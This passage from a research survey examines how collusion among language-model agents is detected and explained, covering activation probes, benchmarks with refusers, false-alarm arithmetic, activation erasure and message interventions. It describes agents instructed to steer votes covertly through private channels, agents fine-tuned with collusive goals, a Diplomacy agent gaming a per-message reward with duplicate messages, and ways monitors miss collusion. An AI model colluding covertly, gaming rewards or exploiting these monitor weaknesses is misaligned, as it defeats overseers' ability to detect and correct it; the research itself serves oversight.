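A probe needs examples of the behaviour it should detect, and real examples of collusion are scarce. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe AcMAS, a detector that uses examples of normal behaviour instead. They built it to find agents that an attacker has compromised through hidden instructions, manipulated tool results or false memories. They did not build it for collusion, but the same design could in principle flag any unusual internal state.

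To set up AcMAS, the operator records activations from normal runs at the final layer and last token, scales each list to length 1, and averages them. For a new agent with activations **h** and a normal average **μ**, the detector calculates

δ = 1 − cos(**h**, **μ**).

The method flags an agent if δ exceeds a threshold (0.12 by default). An agent whose cosine similarity to the average is 0.95 has a δ of 0.05 and passes, and one at 0.80 has a δ of 0.20 and is flagged. Computing the average requires only normal runs, but Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled attacks, so the method still depends partly on examples of attacks. A system with several different models needs a separate average for each model.

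AcMAS checks each agent separately, whereas the similarity method compares the agents in a group. AcMAS can therefore work when agents act at irregular times, but it does not look for a pattern across the group.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on five datasets, with agents acting either in rounds or independently. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.92 and 0.95. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal agents. That rate is high for a large group, because at 5% per agent, ten normal agents would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the errors were independent.

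AcMAS can also respond to an alarm by shifting the agent's activations towards the normal average and having it answer again. With this correction, groups under attack finished 98% of their tasks on average, compared with 83% under a rival method that removes suspected agents. These figures include tasks finished with wrong answers, but on the three datasets where accuracy was measured, it stayed close to its level without an attack.

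The main weakness of AcMAS is that a change of task can look like an attack. When Xu and colleagues built the average from 100 normal runs on commonsense questions and then switched to a task involving tools, the detector flagged every normal agent. It still flagged them all after the researchers added 100 normal runs from the new task to the average. The false-alarm rate fell to 16% with 200 added runs and 7% with 300. Discarding the old average and building a new one is faster, needing only 50 to 100 runs. An auditor using AcMAS to look for collusion would therefore need a record of the same agents doing the same kind of work honestly, and would still have to find out whether collusion or something else unusual had caused an alarm.

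## Checking what a collusion probe has learned

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of agents in its training data. In the committee runs that Rose and colleagues used, colluders differed from honest agents in at least three ways: they had received an instruction to collude, they had a collusive goal, and they had decided to act on it. A probe could score perfectly by detecting only the instruction. It would then also flag an agent that refused the instruction, as an operator would want it to do.

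Mohsin and Rahman designed a benchmark to distinguish these possibilities. They treat the instruction, the goal and the decision as separate variables, and list which of them differ in each comparison between groups of agents. We can attribute a high AUROC to one variable only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what that variable causes the agents to write.

| Comparison | What differs |
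|---|---|
| Instructed colluders and uninstructed agents | Instruction, goal and decision |
| Instructed colluders and instructed refusers | A refusal note, goal and decision |
| The same two groups, with the instruction, note and private messages deleted | Only the public replies |
| Agents with the same prompt that chose to join or not to join | Decision |
| Agents with and without a goal trained into their weights | Weights, goal and decision |

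Earlier tests of collusion probes used the comparison in the top row, which cannot separate the three variables. The other comparisons also have flaws. For example, when agents freely choose whether to join, those that do may differ from the rest in other ways, because nobody assigned the choice at random. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

### A benchmark with refusers

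The committee task reuses Rose and colleagues' 50 scenarios. Three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a target option. Some agents, chosen at random, receive extra instructions starting in round one, two or three. In a second task, a review board decides whether to merge a code change that contains a hidden flaw.

| Type of committee run | What the selected agents receive | Runs |
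|---|---|---|
| Collusion | An instruction to steer the vote unnoticed, and a private channel | 1,000 |
| Refusal | The same, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 |
| Honest coordination | An honest reason to confer, and a private channel | 600 |
| Open pressure | A reason to favour the target that everyone may know about | 300 |
| Control | Nothing | 700 |
| Free choice | The collusion instruction, plus a statement that joining is up to them | 900 |
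| Honest free choice | An honest reason to confer, which they may decline | 200 |
| Lone deceiver | The collusion instruction, but no partners | 300 |

Mohsin and Rahman report that the benchmark has 2,500 committee runs and 1,476 code-review runs, but the counts they list for each type of committee run add up to 4,300. Their main committee test compares the 1,000 collusion attempts with 1,900 harmless runs (refusal, honest coordination, open pressure and control).

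Every instruction has five wordings. The researchers tested each probe on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising phrases.

### Scoring before the vote

An attempt counts as successful if every colluder votes for the target, which happened in 412 of the 1,000 attempts. Every successful run therefore contains votes for the target, and honest runs rarely do. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the target, without using a model, had an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detected no collusion, while two language-model judges that read the public conversation had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.97 after the vote.

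The control is to score every attempt, including the failures, before anyone votes. Its importance depends on the task. In code review, honest boards also approve some changes, so the vote rule detected only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUROC was 0.98.

Mohsin and Rahman say that Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues' own account is unclear. One passage describes averaging the activations over the three rounds of discussion before the vote, while another places the measurement in the final round, when the agents write their votes. In either case, they had discarded the failed attempts.

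### Instruction or decision?

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by the published method, using only colluders and honest agents. The probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Before the vote, it detected 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

AcMAS, which looks for departures from normal activations, had the same problem. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents with no extra instructions.

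An obvious remedy is to add the refusers and other harmless look-alikes to the training data as negative examples. The resulting probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts before the vote, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. But it could have done this by detecting the instruction and checking for the refusal note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages, and had the model process the same public replies again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

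Deleting text gives the probe inputs unlike any it trained on, which could explain part of the fall. Another comparison avoids this problem. Some colluders received the instruction but never acted on it, neither making a private deal nor voting for the target. The probe flagged 59% of those runs, compared with 90% of runs where the colluders acted. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the instruction, and a smaller part from what the agents decided.

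The result replicated only partly elsewhere. Mohsin and Rahman had preregistered that a replication required an AUROC of at least 0.90 with the instruction and at most 0.75 without it. The result replicated in code review, where the AUROC without the instruction was 0.746. Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B narrowly missed the threshold, at 0.774 and 0.797 without the instruction, so their probes may retain somewhat more information about the decision.

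Probes for deception in single models behave similarly. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer questions falsely, but they may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of cases. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had not. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the responses made no claims that could be true or false.

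A probe that detects instructions can still be useful. An attacker may slip an instruction into an agent's input where the operator doesn't see it, and then an alarm is valuable even if the agent refuses. The probe is less useful if the operator can read every prompt, because the instruction is in plain text. Even a simple word-count classifier that read the prompts caught 49% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

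### Shortcuts and matched examples

Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier to detect collusion without a model's activations, using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluders from honest control agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but from agents that refused to collude with an AUROC of only 0.542. A probe that scores 0.9 against honest control agents may therefore have learned little more than differences in how the experiment was set up.

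*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a larger effect in probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. Position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

To fix this, they added matched negatives to the training data: for each attack, the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In applications the probes had trained on, this cut the false alarm rate on conversations without an injection from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. But in new applications, the median share of plain-text attacks flagged at the default threshold fell from 95% to 58%.

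Newer collusion detectors still need this kind of control. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce. Just before replying, 86% of colluders running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top candidates, compared with 33% of the same agents given honest instructions. But the colluders' instructions ask for concealment, so the words may reflect what the agents were reading. Agents that refused to collude under the same instructions would be a better comparison.

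Their detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. It needs no labelled examples, and its average AUROC on the committee runs was 0.921. But it could still be detecting a shared secret instruction rather than collusion, because the two colluders are the only agents that share one. On Rose and colleagues' six new families of scenarios, where honest agents have different roles, J-PACT scored 0.519.

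### How much the public messages reveal

Researchers often justify probes by showing that they outperform monitors that read the agents' messages. But in 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of the code review attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A monitor that reads only the public discussion can find little evidence of collusion in those runs, however capable it is.

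To measure this limit, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. On a sample of 60 messages, the model agreed with the majority of three human labellers 97% of the time. They then trained a classifier on every agent's public position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of committee attempts, while the stronger probe caught 86%. The classifier caught none of the attempts where no colluder argued for the target, while the probe caught 77% of them.

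This classifier, which Mohsin and Rahman call an upper bound, is one only for monitors that use the agents' stated positions. A Mistral-Small-24B judge that read the same public discussions caught 25% of attempts, five times as many as the classifier, presumably by using other cues such as tone. The most that a monitor could catch from public text is therefore unknown, though it may still be far below the probe's result.

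The probe's lead also comes largely from reading activations that reflect the secret instruction, which the public messages do not contain. The comparison supports using activations when an operator can't see the instructions, but it doesn't show that the probe is better at recognising collusion from the same evidence.

Most silent attempts failed, and only 19% of successful attempts were silent. Relying on text is therefore less of a problem than the 57% figure suggests for an operator who mainly wants to prevent harmful outcomes, but more of a problem for one who wants to know which agents are willing to collude.

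### Training on free choices

One way to stop the instruction from predicting the label is to give every agent the same instruction and let each decide whether to join the scheme. In the free-choice runs, 1,802 agents joined and 560 did not. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe to distinguish the two groups. For the joiners, they used only the 674 agents that both agreed in private and voted for the target. The table compares this probe with the stronger of the two earlier probes, trained on instructed colluders and harmless look-alikes.

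| Test | Instruction-trained probe | Choice-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, agents that joined against those that did not | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, the same with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Recall before the vote at 1% false alarms | 0.86 | 0.45 |

The 0.73 is evidence that a probe can detect the decision even with the instruction deleted. The signal is modest and depends on the labels. When Mohsin and Rahman counted any agent that voted for the target as a joiner, the figure was 0.62. Without the instruction, the groups differ only in their public replies, so the probe may be detecting faint signs of the decision in that text.

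The choice-trained probe is still a weak monitor. Its recall was only 0.19 at first, and rose to 0.45 after the researchers added harmless runs to its training data, including runs in which honest agents were free to confer. Honest agents that coordinated caused its worst false alarms, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind. Adding more examples of agents joining in collusion did not help.

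### A goal trained into the weights

The opposite test leaves out the instruction from the start. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders that had acted, with the instruction deleted, so that it learned to pursue the target without being told to. They fine-tuned another copy on the replies of honest coordinators. In ten new scenarios, they ran the coalition's agents on the collusive copy, the honest copy or the original model, and gave every agent the same honest prompt.

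The training worked in a pilot, where agents on the collusive copy voted for the target 96% of the time and agents on the other two versions never did. The instruction-trained probe distinguished agents on the collusive copy from those on the honest copy with an AUROC of 0.995, and the choice-trained probe scored 0.928. None of the prompts mentioned collusion, so these scores can't come from detecting an instruction.

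The public text doesn't fully explain the result either. The two probes still scored 0.991 and 0.891 on messages that agents wrote before anyone in the coalition had publicly argued for the target. When the researchers also excluded everything after the first private argument for the target, only 133 messages from the collusive copy remained. The instruction-trained probe scored 0.970 on these, but the choice-trained probe scored 0.668, with a confidence interval that reached chance.

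Mohsin and Rahman take their results to mean that probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether the goal came from a prompt or from training. The evidence fits this reading, but fine-tuning on colluders' replies may also leave traces of the replies' style, which the honest copy doesn't control for. The fine-tuned agents had also learned to push the option the evidence did not support, which is closer to coordinated sabotage than to collusion for a particular motive. The test covers only one collusive copy and ten scenarios.

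The thresholds also did not carry over. At the threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, the instruction-trained probe flagged every run with the collusive copy, but also 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% of runs with the original model. The choice-trained probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

### Emergent collusion

The evidence for probes is weakest for collusion that nobody asked for, which may be an operator's main concern. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in an environment from Shi and others (2026), in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough for the other to check properly. When the agents ran on Qwen3-32B, at least one accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds.

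| Method | AUROC on emergent collusion |
|---|---|
| Sorted activations | 0.73 |
| Similarity | 0.64 |
| Gap | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.49 |

Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, although all five had been perfect on Qwen3-32B's committee runs. Even the 0.73 is uncertain, because the 480 rounds come from only 48 runs and rounds within a run are not independent. It is also unclear whether the positive cases are collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have judged badly, and one careless reviewer is enough for a round to count as positive.

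Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on runs that Shi and others had released. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. An auditor who had replaced text monitoring with this probe would have missed collusion that was easy to see in the text.

Rose and colleagues also simulated a message board like the one in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent could post a solution for others to use. In 1,152 runs with GPT-OSS-120B, only four agents posted one. The probes scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but four positive cases are far too few to support a conclusion. The researchers had also trained the probes on a different model, whose activations they cut to fit.

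Research on lying suggests that training on uninstructed cases may help. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), a probe trained on spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception. But in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that was nearly perfect on instructed lies flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle, so they may have been harder for any detector to catch.

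Until researchers have more runs with clear emergent collusion, a low score from a probe trained on instructed collusion should not reassure an operator that agents aren't colluding.

### When collusion is rare

Even a probe with good recall produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. If a share p of runs is collusive, the probe's recall is r and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

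pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Mohsin and Rahman's best probe had 0.86 recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one run in 1,000 is collusive, then among 100,000 runs such a probe would catch 86 of the 100 collusive runs and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 86 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

Even so, a reviewer who looked only at the flagged runs would check about 1% of all runs and see 86% of the collusive ones.

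A stricter threshold helps if recall stays high. On a larger set of harmless runs, Mohsin and Rahman's probe still caught 70% of attempts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which would make about 41% of alarms real. Other probes lose far more recall. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by single agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall fell from 57% to 19% when the permitted false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 1%.

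The false-alarm rate can also change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between their two tasks, keeping a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 2.5%, with the same recall, about 3% of alarms would be real. Operators can correct this without examples of collusion by resetting the threshold on harmless runs of the new task. Recall at a fixed threshold also tends to fall when agents know that a monitor is reading their activations.

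### A checklist for collusion monitors

The table combines Mohsin and Rahman's protocol with Rose and colleagues' recommendation to test detectors on emergent collusion as well. Several of the checks only require rescoring existing runs.

| Control | Mistake it can expose | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the outcome | Detecting the result of the vote | Rescore existing runs |
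| Include agents that receive the instruction and refuse | Detecting the instruction | New runs |
| Delete the instruction and score the same replies | Detecting the instruction or a refusal note | Rescore existing runs |
| Compare agents that had the same prompt but chose differently | Detecting the prompt instead of the choice | New runs |
| Train a classifier on length, position and group size alone | Detecting the layout of the experiment | Reuse existing runs |
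| Measure how much the public messages reveal | Mistaking extra information for better detection | Label the messages |
| Train the goal into the weights, with no instruction | Detecting only instructions | Fine-tuning and new runs |
| Test on emergent collusion | Assuming that instructed collusion is representative | New runs, with careful labels |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with confidence intervals | Relying on a high AUROC | Many more harmless runs |
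| Set the threshold on unseen wordings and each new task | Assuming that the false-alarm rate will hold | Harmless runs of each task |

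## Explaining group behaviour by intervention and feature analysis

A probe or a synergy measure can show that something unusual is happening in a group, but not what causes it. To find the cause, a researcher changes one part of the system, runs it again and checks whether the behaviour changes. The table lists four kinds of change, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Intervention | What it can establish | Cost and main weakness |
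|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace a message, then rerun | Whether the message changed what happened next | Some extra runs; the replacement may itself confuse the receiver |
| Swap one agent for another | Whether the outcome depends on who fills that role | New runs for each combination; two models differ in many ways |
| Edit an agent's activations | Whether the model uses a particular internal feature | Access to the model's internals; strong edits can garble its text |
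| Retrain an agent | Whether a goal, incentive or experience produces the behaviour | Training and new runs; training may change other things too |

### Counterfactual influence

A message matters if the receiver would have acted differently after another one. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a number, first for actions and then for messages. The researcher holds the receiver's situation fixed and finds its probability of each action a after the real message m. These probabilities are then compared with p(a), the average over all the messages the sender might have sent, weighted by how likely each one was. The influence of m is

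Σ p(a | m) log₂ [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where the sum runs over the receiver's actions.

Suppose seller A is equally likely to write "hold" or "cut". Seller B keeps its price high 90% of the time after "hold" and 30% of the time after "cut", so its average is 60%. The influence of "hold" is

0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.33 bits,

and the influence of "cut" is 0.27 bits. Their average, 0.30 bits, is the mutual information between A's message and B's action in that situation.

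The measure depends on the sender's habits as well as the receiver's response. If A wrote "hold" 95% of the time, B's average would rise to 87% and the influence of "hold" would fall to 0.006 bits, even though B would respond to each message as before. Researchers should therefore report the underlying probabilities, here 90% and 30%, along with the influence.

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents during training for influencing other agents. In two games where agents collect apples from a shared supply, groups that included these agents collected more. One agent learned to move only when it was heading for an apple, so a neighbour could learn from its movements about apples the neighbour could not see. This influence was helpful, but a manipulative message could earn an equally high reward.

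Messages can also contain information that no other agent uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change another agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on matrix games with new random payoffs each round. The messages each agent sent predicted its own next action, but they did so equally well when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The agents therefore could not have learned to signal because signalling helped them. The correlation arose because the same network layers produced both the message and the action, and it almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

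The measured influence of a message also depends on what replaces it. Blanking it out may exaggerate its influence, because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, an agent that has never seen a blank message may fail even if the original contained nothing useful. They suggest sampling alternatives from the sender instead. Replacements that fit badly may understate the influence. *Thought Branches* (2025), which edited the reasoning of single models, found that sentences from outside sources often read as out of place, and that the model ignored or soon overrode them.

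### Changing messages between language models

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested the messages a coordinator sends to advise an executor that takes a single action. Some tasks had a condition, such as an approval, that might not have been met. The executor could check the condition before acting, act directly, or do nothing. Zhu generated the coordinator's message once, then gave the executor that message, a neutral placebo in the same format, or no message.

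| | Real message | Placebo | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule when the condition was not met | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Completed the task when the condition was met | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

The messages caused most of the violations, but they also made the executor much more useful. A follow-up analysis traced the harm to messages in which the coordinator recommended acting directly. After this advice, the executor broke the rule in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 of 219 when a neutral text replaced it. When the coordinator recommended checking first, there were no violations in 713 cases, compared with 39 with the neutral text. Zhu designed this analysis after seeing earlier results, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

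Differences between models also matched the advice they gave. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly, and its real messages caused no extra violations. Qwen3 Next recommended it in 78 of 240 cases, and its messages raised violations by 31.7 percentage points. Because each model both wrote the messages and acted on them, we can't tell whether a Sonnet executor would have resisted bad advice. Giving Qwen's messages to a Sonnet executor would answer this.

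A changed outcome after one rerun is weak evidence that the intervention caused the change, because language model output is partly random. When Zhu reran identical prompts, the action changed in 14 of 192 cases. Researchers should rerun the unchanged system as often as the changed one.

Smaller edits can show which part of a message matters. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) changed a message's final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion, but left the rest of the reasoning intact. This significantly affected the receiver's answer in four of the nine combinations tested. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) extends the distinction between signalling and listening by asking whether the message format can hold the necessary information, whether the sender selects the right evidence, and whether the receiver uses it correctly. A team's final score can't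 distinguish between these three factors. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports the same problem when agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, because effects that partly cancel out can produce similar scores.

Testing one message at a time can miss effects that build up. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds, with or without exchanging a sentence before each move. Without messages, Granite agents changed their action after almost every round. Messages cut their rate of switching by 73.5 percentage points. But when the researchers kept the history fixed and deleted only the latest message, the expected rate of switching changed by less than one point. Most of the effect had presumably built up through earlier messages and moves. To measure the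 full effect of an intervention, researchers need to let the group keep interacting after the change.

### Erasing a direction from the activations

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but the model may not use that information when it acts. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations while they wrote. For a direction **d** of length 1, the erasure changes the activations **h** to

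**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**.

For example, erasing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

The erasure cut the rate of successful collusion from 0.41 to 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.35). Erasing a random direction gave a rate of 0.43, so the drop is unlikely to be a side effect of interfering with the model. Adding the direction to the activations of agents that had refused to collude did not make them collude, even when the addition was strong enough to garble their text.

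A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour can't occur without it, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. This direction contributes to collusion but is not strictly necessary for it, since erasing it left nearly two-thirds of the original success rate. The model may also represent the same goal in other directions, so erasing more of them might have had a larger effect.

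Adding the direction also did not make refusers collude. However, the refusers' prompts still contained a note that they had decided not to take part, which the added direction had to overcome. Testing agents that were free to choose would be fairer. Both results fit Mohsin and Rahman's view that their probe mostly detects an active collusive goal.

Since success depends only on the colluders' own votes, the experiment doesn't show how often the committee as a whole reached a different decision.

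Lorè and colleagues found a larger effect in the prisoner's dilemma. They identified a direction that separated cooperative messages from selfish ones and erased it each time a Qwen agent chose an action. Over whole games, the rate of switching rose from 6% to 70%. The agents alternated confidently instead of choosing at random, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation. But the researchers did not repeat the erasure with a random direction, so they can't rule out such damage.

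### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features without labelled examples. It is a small neural network that converts activations **x** into a much longer list of numbers,

**z** = ReLU(W**x** + **b**),

and then tries to reconstruct **x** from **z**. W and **b** are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large totals in **z**, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and infer what it represents, such as references to Napoleon.

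*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes these features as linear probes without known labels, and notes that the list may be incomplete, so a concept's absence from the list is not evidence that the model lacks it. Researchers can also edit the features they find. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reads features from agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, then raises or lowers selected ones to change the agents' behaviour.

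### From features to hypotheses in Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how a model changed as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They trained Qwen3-235B in two runs, only one of which improved its play. They then fed the transcripts to another model, Gemma 3 27B, and extracted features from its activations, so the features describe what the Qwen agent wrote, not how it produced that text.

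The researchers calculated how strongly each feature's activity correlated with the stage of training. A language model then described the top features and rated how interesting they were, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings. A language model next grouped features that captured similar behaviour and wrote a hypothesis for each group. One group contained references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, and its hypothesis was that the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona. For comparison, other language models summarised the transcripts and proposed hypotheses directly.

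Three experts rated how helpful the hypotheses seemed. Language-model judges and human volunteers then saw pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts' rating, from 0 to 1 | Significantly helped the judges | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
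| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Transcript summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but most of those hypotheses made volunteers less accurate. Without a hypothesis, volunteers were right about 48% of the time. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" raised this to 100%, and the hypothesis about the imperial persona raised it to 83%. The hypothesis that deception increased lowered it to 25%, and the hypothesis that willingness to take risks increased lowered it to 22%. These last two hypotheses may still be true, since a short passage rarely shows whether a promise was later broken. The individual figures are also very uncertain, because there were only about 15 responses per hypothesis.

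Some feature-based hypotheses also failed. One, that the agent increasingly used foreign languages, helped the judges but lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 28 points, partly because several of the passage pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language.

The 26 out of 29 result is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the passages. For a behaviour that was supposed to increase, they took the late passage from places where the feature was active and the early passage at random. A judge could therefore succeed by recognising the behaviour, even if it was no more common late in training. In a separate comparison, the researchers drew both passages at random, and hypotheses improved accuracy by only 7 to 8 points on average.

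Yan and colleagues also put ten of the hypotheses into the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The reported p-value of 0.006 matches 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten games, which would give about 0.05. The experiment also can't show which of the ten hypotheses helped, or whether any sensible advice would have worked as well.

The features were more convincing as a way to notice unexpected behaviour. The training reward included a small bonus for each message, and one feature revealed that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages. It had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both behaviours. Another feature, which tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, differed between the successful and failed runs three training steps before their rewards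 diverged. This is a plausible early warning, but the researchers found it in hindsight by comparing only two runs.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left most causal relationships untested. *CorrSteer* (2025) shows a possible next step. It selects features that correlate with success on a task, then amplifies them to see whether performance improves. A Diplomacy version would have to use features from the model that plays the game, because editing Gemma's activations would not affect Qwen.

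### Agents that learn together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning often uses small networks, so researchers can practically retrain agents under different conditions. Even so, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found little interpretability research on these systems. They proposed using existing methods to identify teams, decode learned messages and track how agents' abilities develop during training. They also warned that explanations can look convincing but have little predictive power.

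*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) examines agents that cook together in the game Overcooked. The study used probes to test whether an agent's memory contained information about its partner's traits, such as speed and competence. One comparison agent trained with the same range of partners but could not influence what they did. This comparison tests whether being able to influence a partner leads an agent to model it, which a probe on a single trained agent could not show.

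Other methods try to explain joint behaviour directly. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) assigns credit to coalitions as well as individuals. In one simulated StarCraft battle, agent 2 lured four enemies away while agents 1 and 3 attacked a fifth. Agent 2 received the highest individual score, and agents 1 and 3 the highest pair score. These scores match what an observer would say, but removing or replacing an agent would test them better.

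*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for situations in which agents' decisions are inconsistent with each other. Large groups remain difficult to explain. According to *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), methods that identify which observations drove an action usually cover only one step at a time, while methods that summarise a whole strategy require too much computation for large groups.

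### Does explaining the agents explain the group?

We could understand every agent perfectly and still not see why the group fails. In Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment, for example, the failure came from combining two sets of local rules, and neither model's activations would have shown the conflict.

Researchers can also intervene on channels and rules and measure the effect on the whole group. Giving both drivers the same rule would test the explanation without examining either model's activations. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment, adding an enforced rule greatly reduced signs of market division while the models stayed the same.

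Changing how a message is presented can affect behaviour as much as changing the model. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested a model's answers under pressure from a jury of peers. The model gave in 98% of the time when the jury's views appeared as tool output, and 76% when they came from named peers.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of a failure in combining agents' answers. The agent that made the final decision correctly chose B when five agents contributed, but chose C when one of them was removed, although two of the remaining four had independently chosen B. Studying those two agents alone would not have revealed the error.

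Interventions on channels can still mislead when several channels have the same effect. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, sellers without a private channel could still match prices through the public listings board. If either channel is enough to keep prices high, removing one at a time will make both look harmless. The researcher has to remove them together, but ten channels that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations to test.

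## Tracing how errors spread

Suppose three agents prepare a sales forecast. The first misreads a report and writes that revenue rose by 12% when it fell by 12%. The second builds the forecast on this figure. The third checks that the arithmetic is right, that no section is missing and that the conclusion follows from the figures, and then approves the forecast. It misses the error because it never checks the revenue figure against the original report.

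This is a cascading failure. The operator can't tell from the wrong forecast alone where the error began or which agents could have stopped it. To find out, researchers insert known errors and follow them through the group.

### Injecting a known error

The basic procedure compares matched pairs of runs:

1. Run the system on a task without interference and save every message.
2. Change one fact in one place, such as a name, date or quantity, and leave the rest of the text alone.
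3. Run the same task again with the same models, settings and order of agents.
4. Compare each agent's input and output across the two runs, and record whether it adopted, corrected or amplified the error.
5. Repeat with other tasks, other errors and other places.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, used this design on question-answering teams with six different workflows. They measured both what each agent received and what it wrote, because an agent that never received the error can't be said to have resisted it. They also measured how much the content changed separately from how wrong each version was, because the clean run may be wrong too. One team of Qwen2.5-14B agents answered only 38% of the questions correctly before anyone injected an error. An agent can also replace one false date with another, which changes the content without making it any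 worse.

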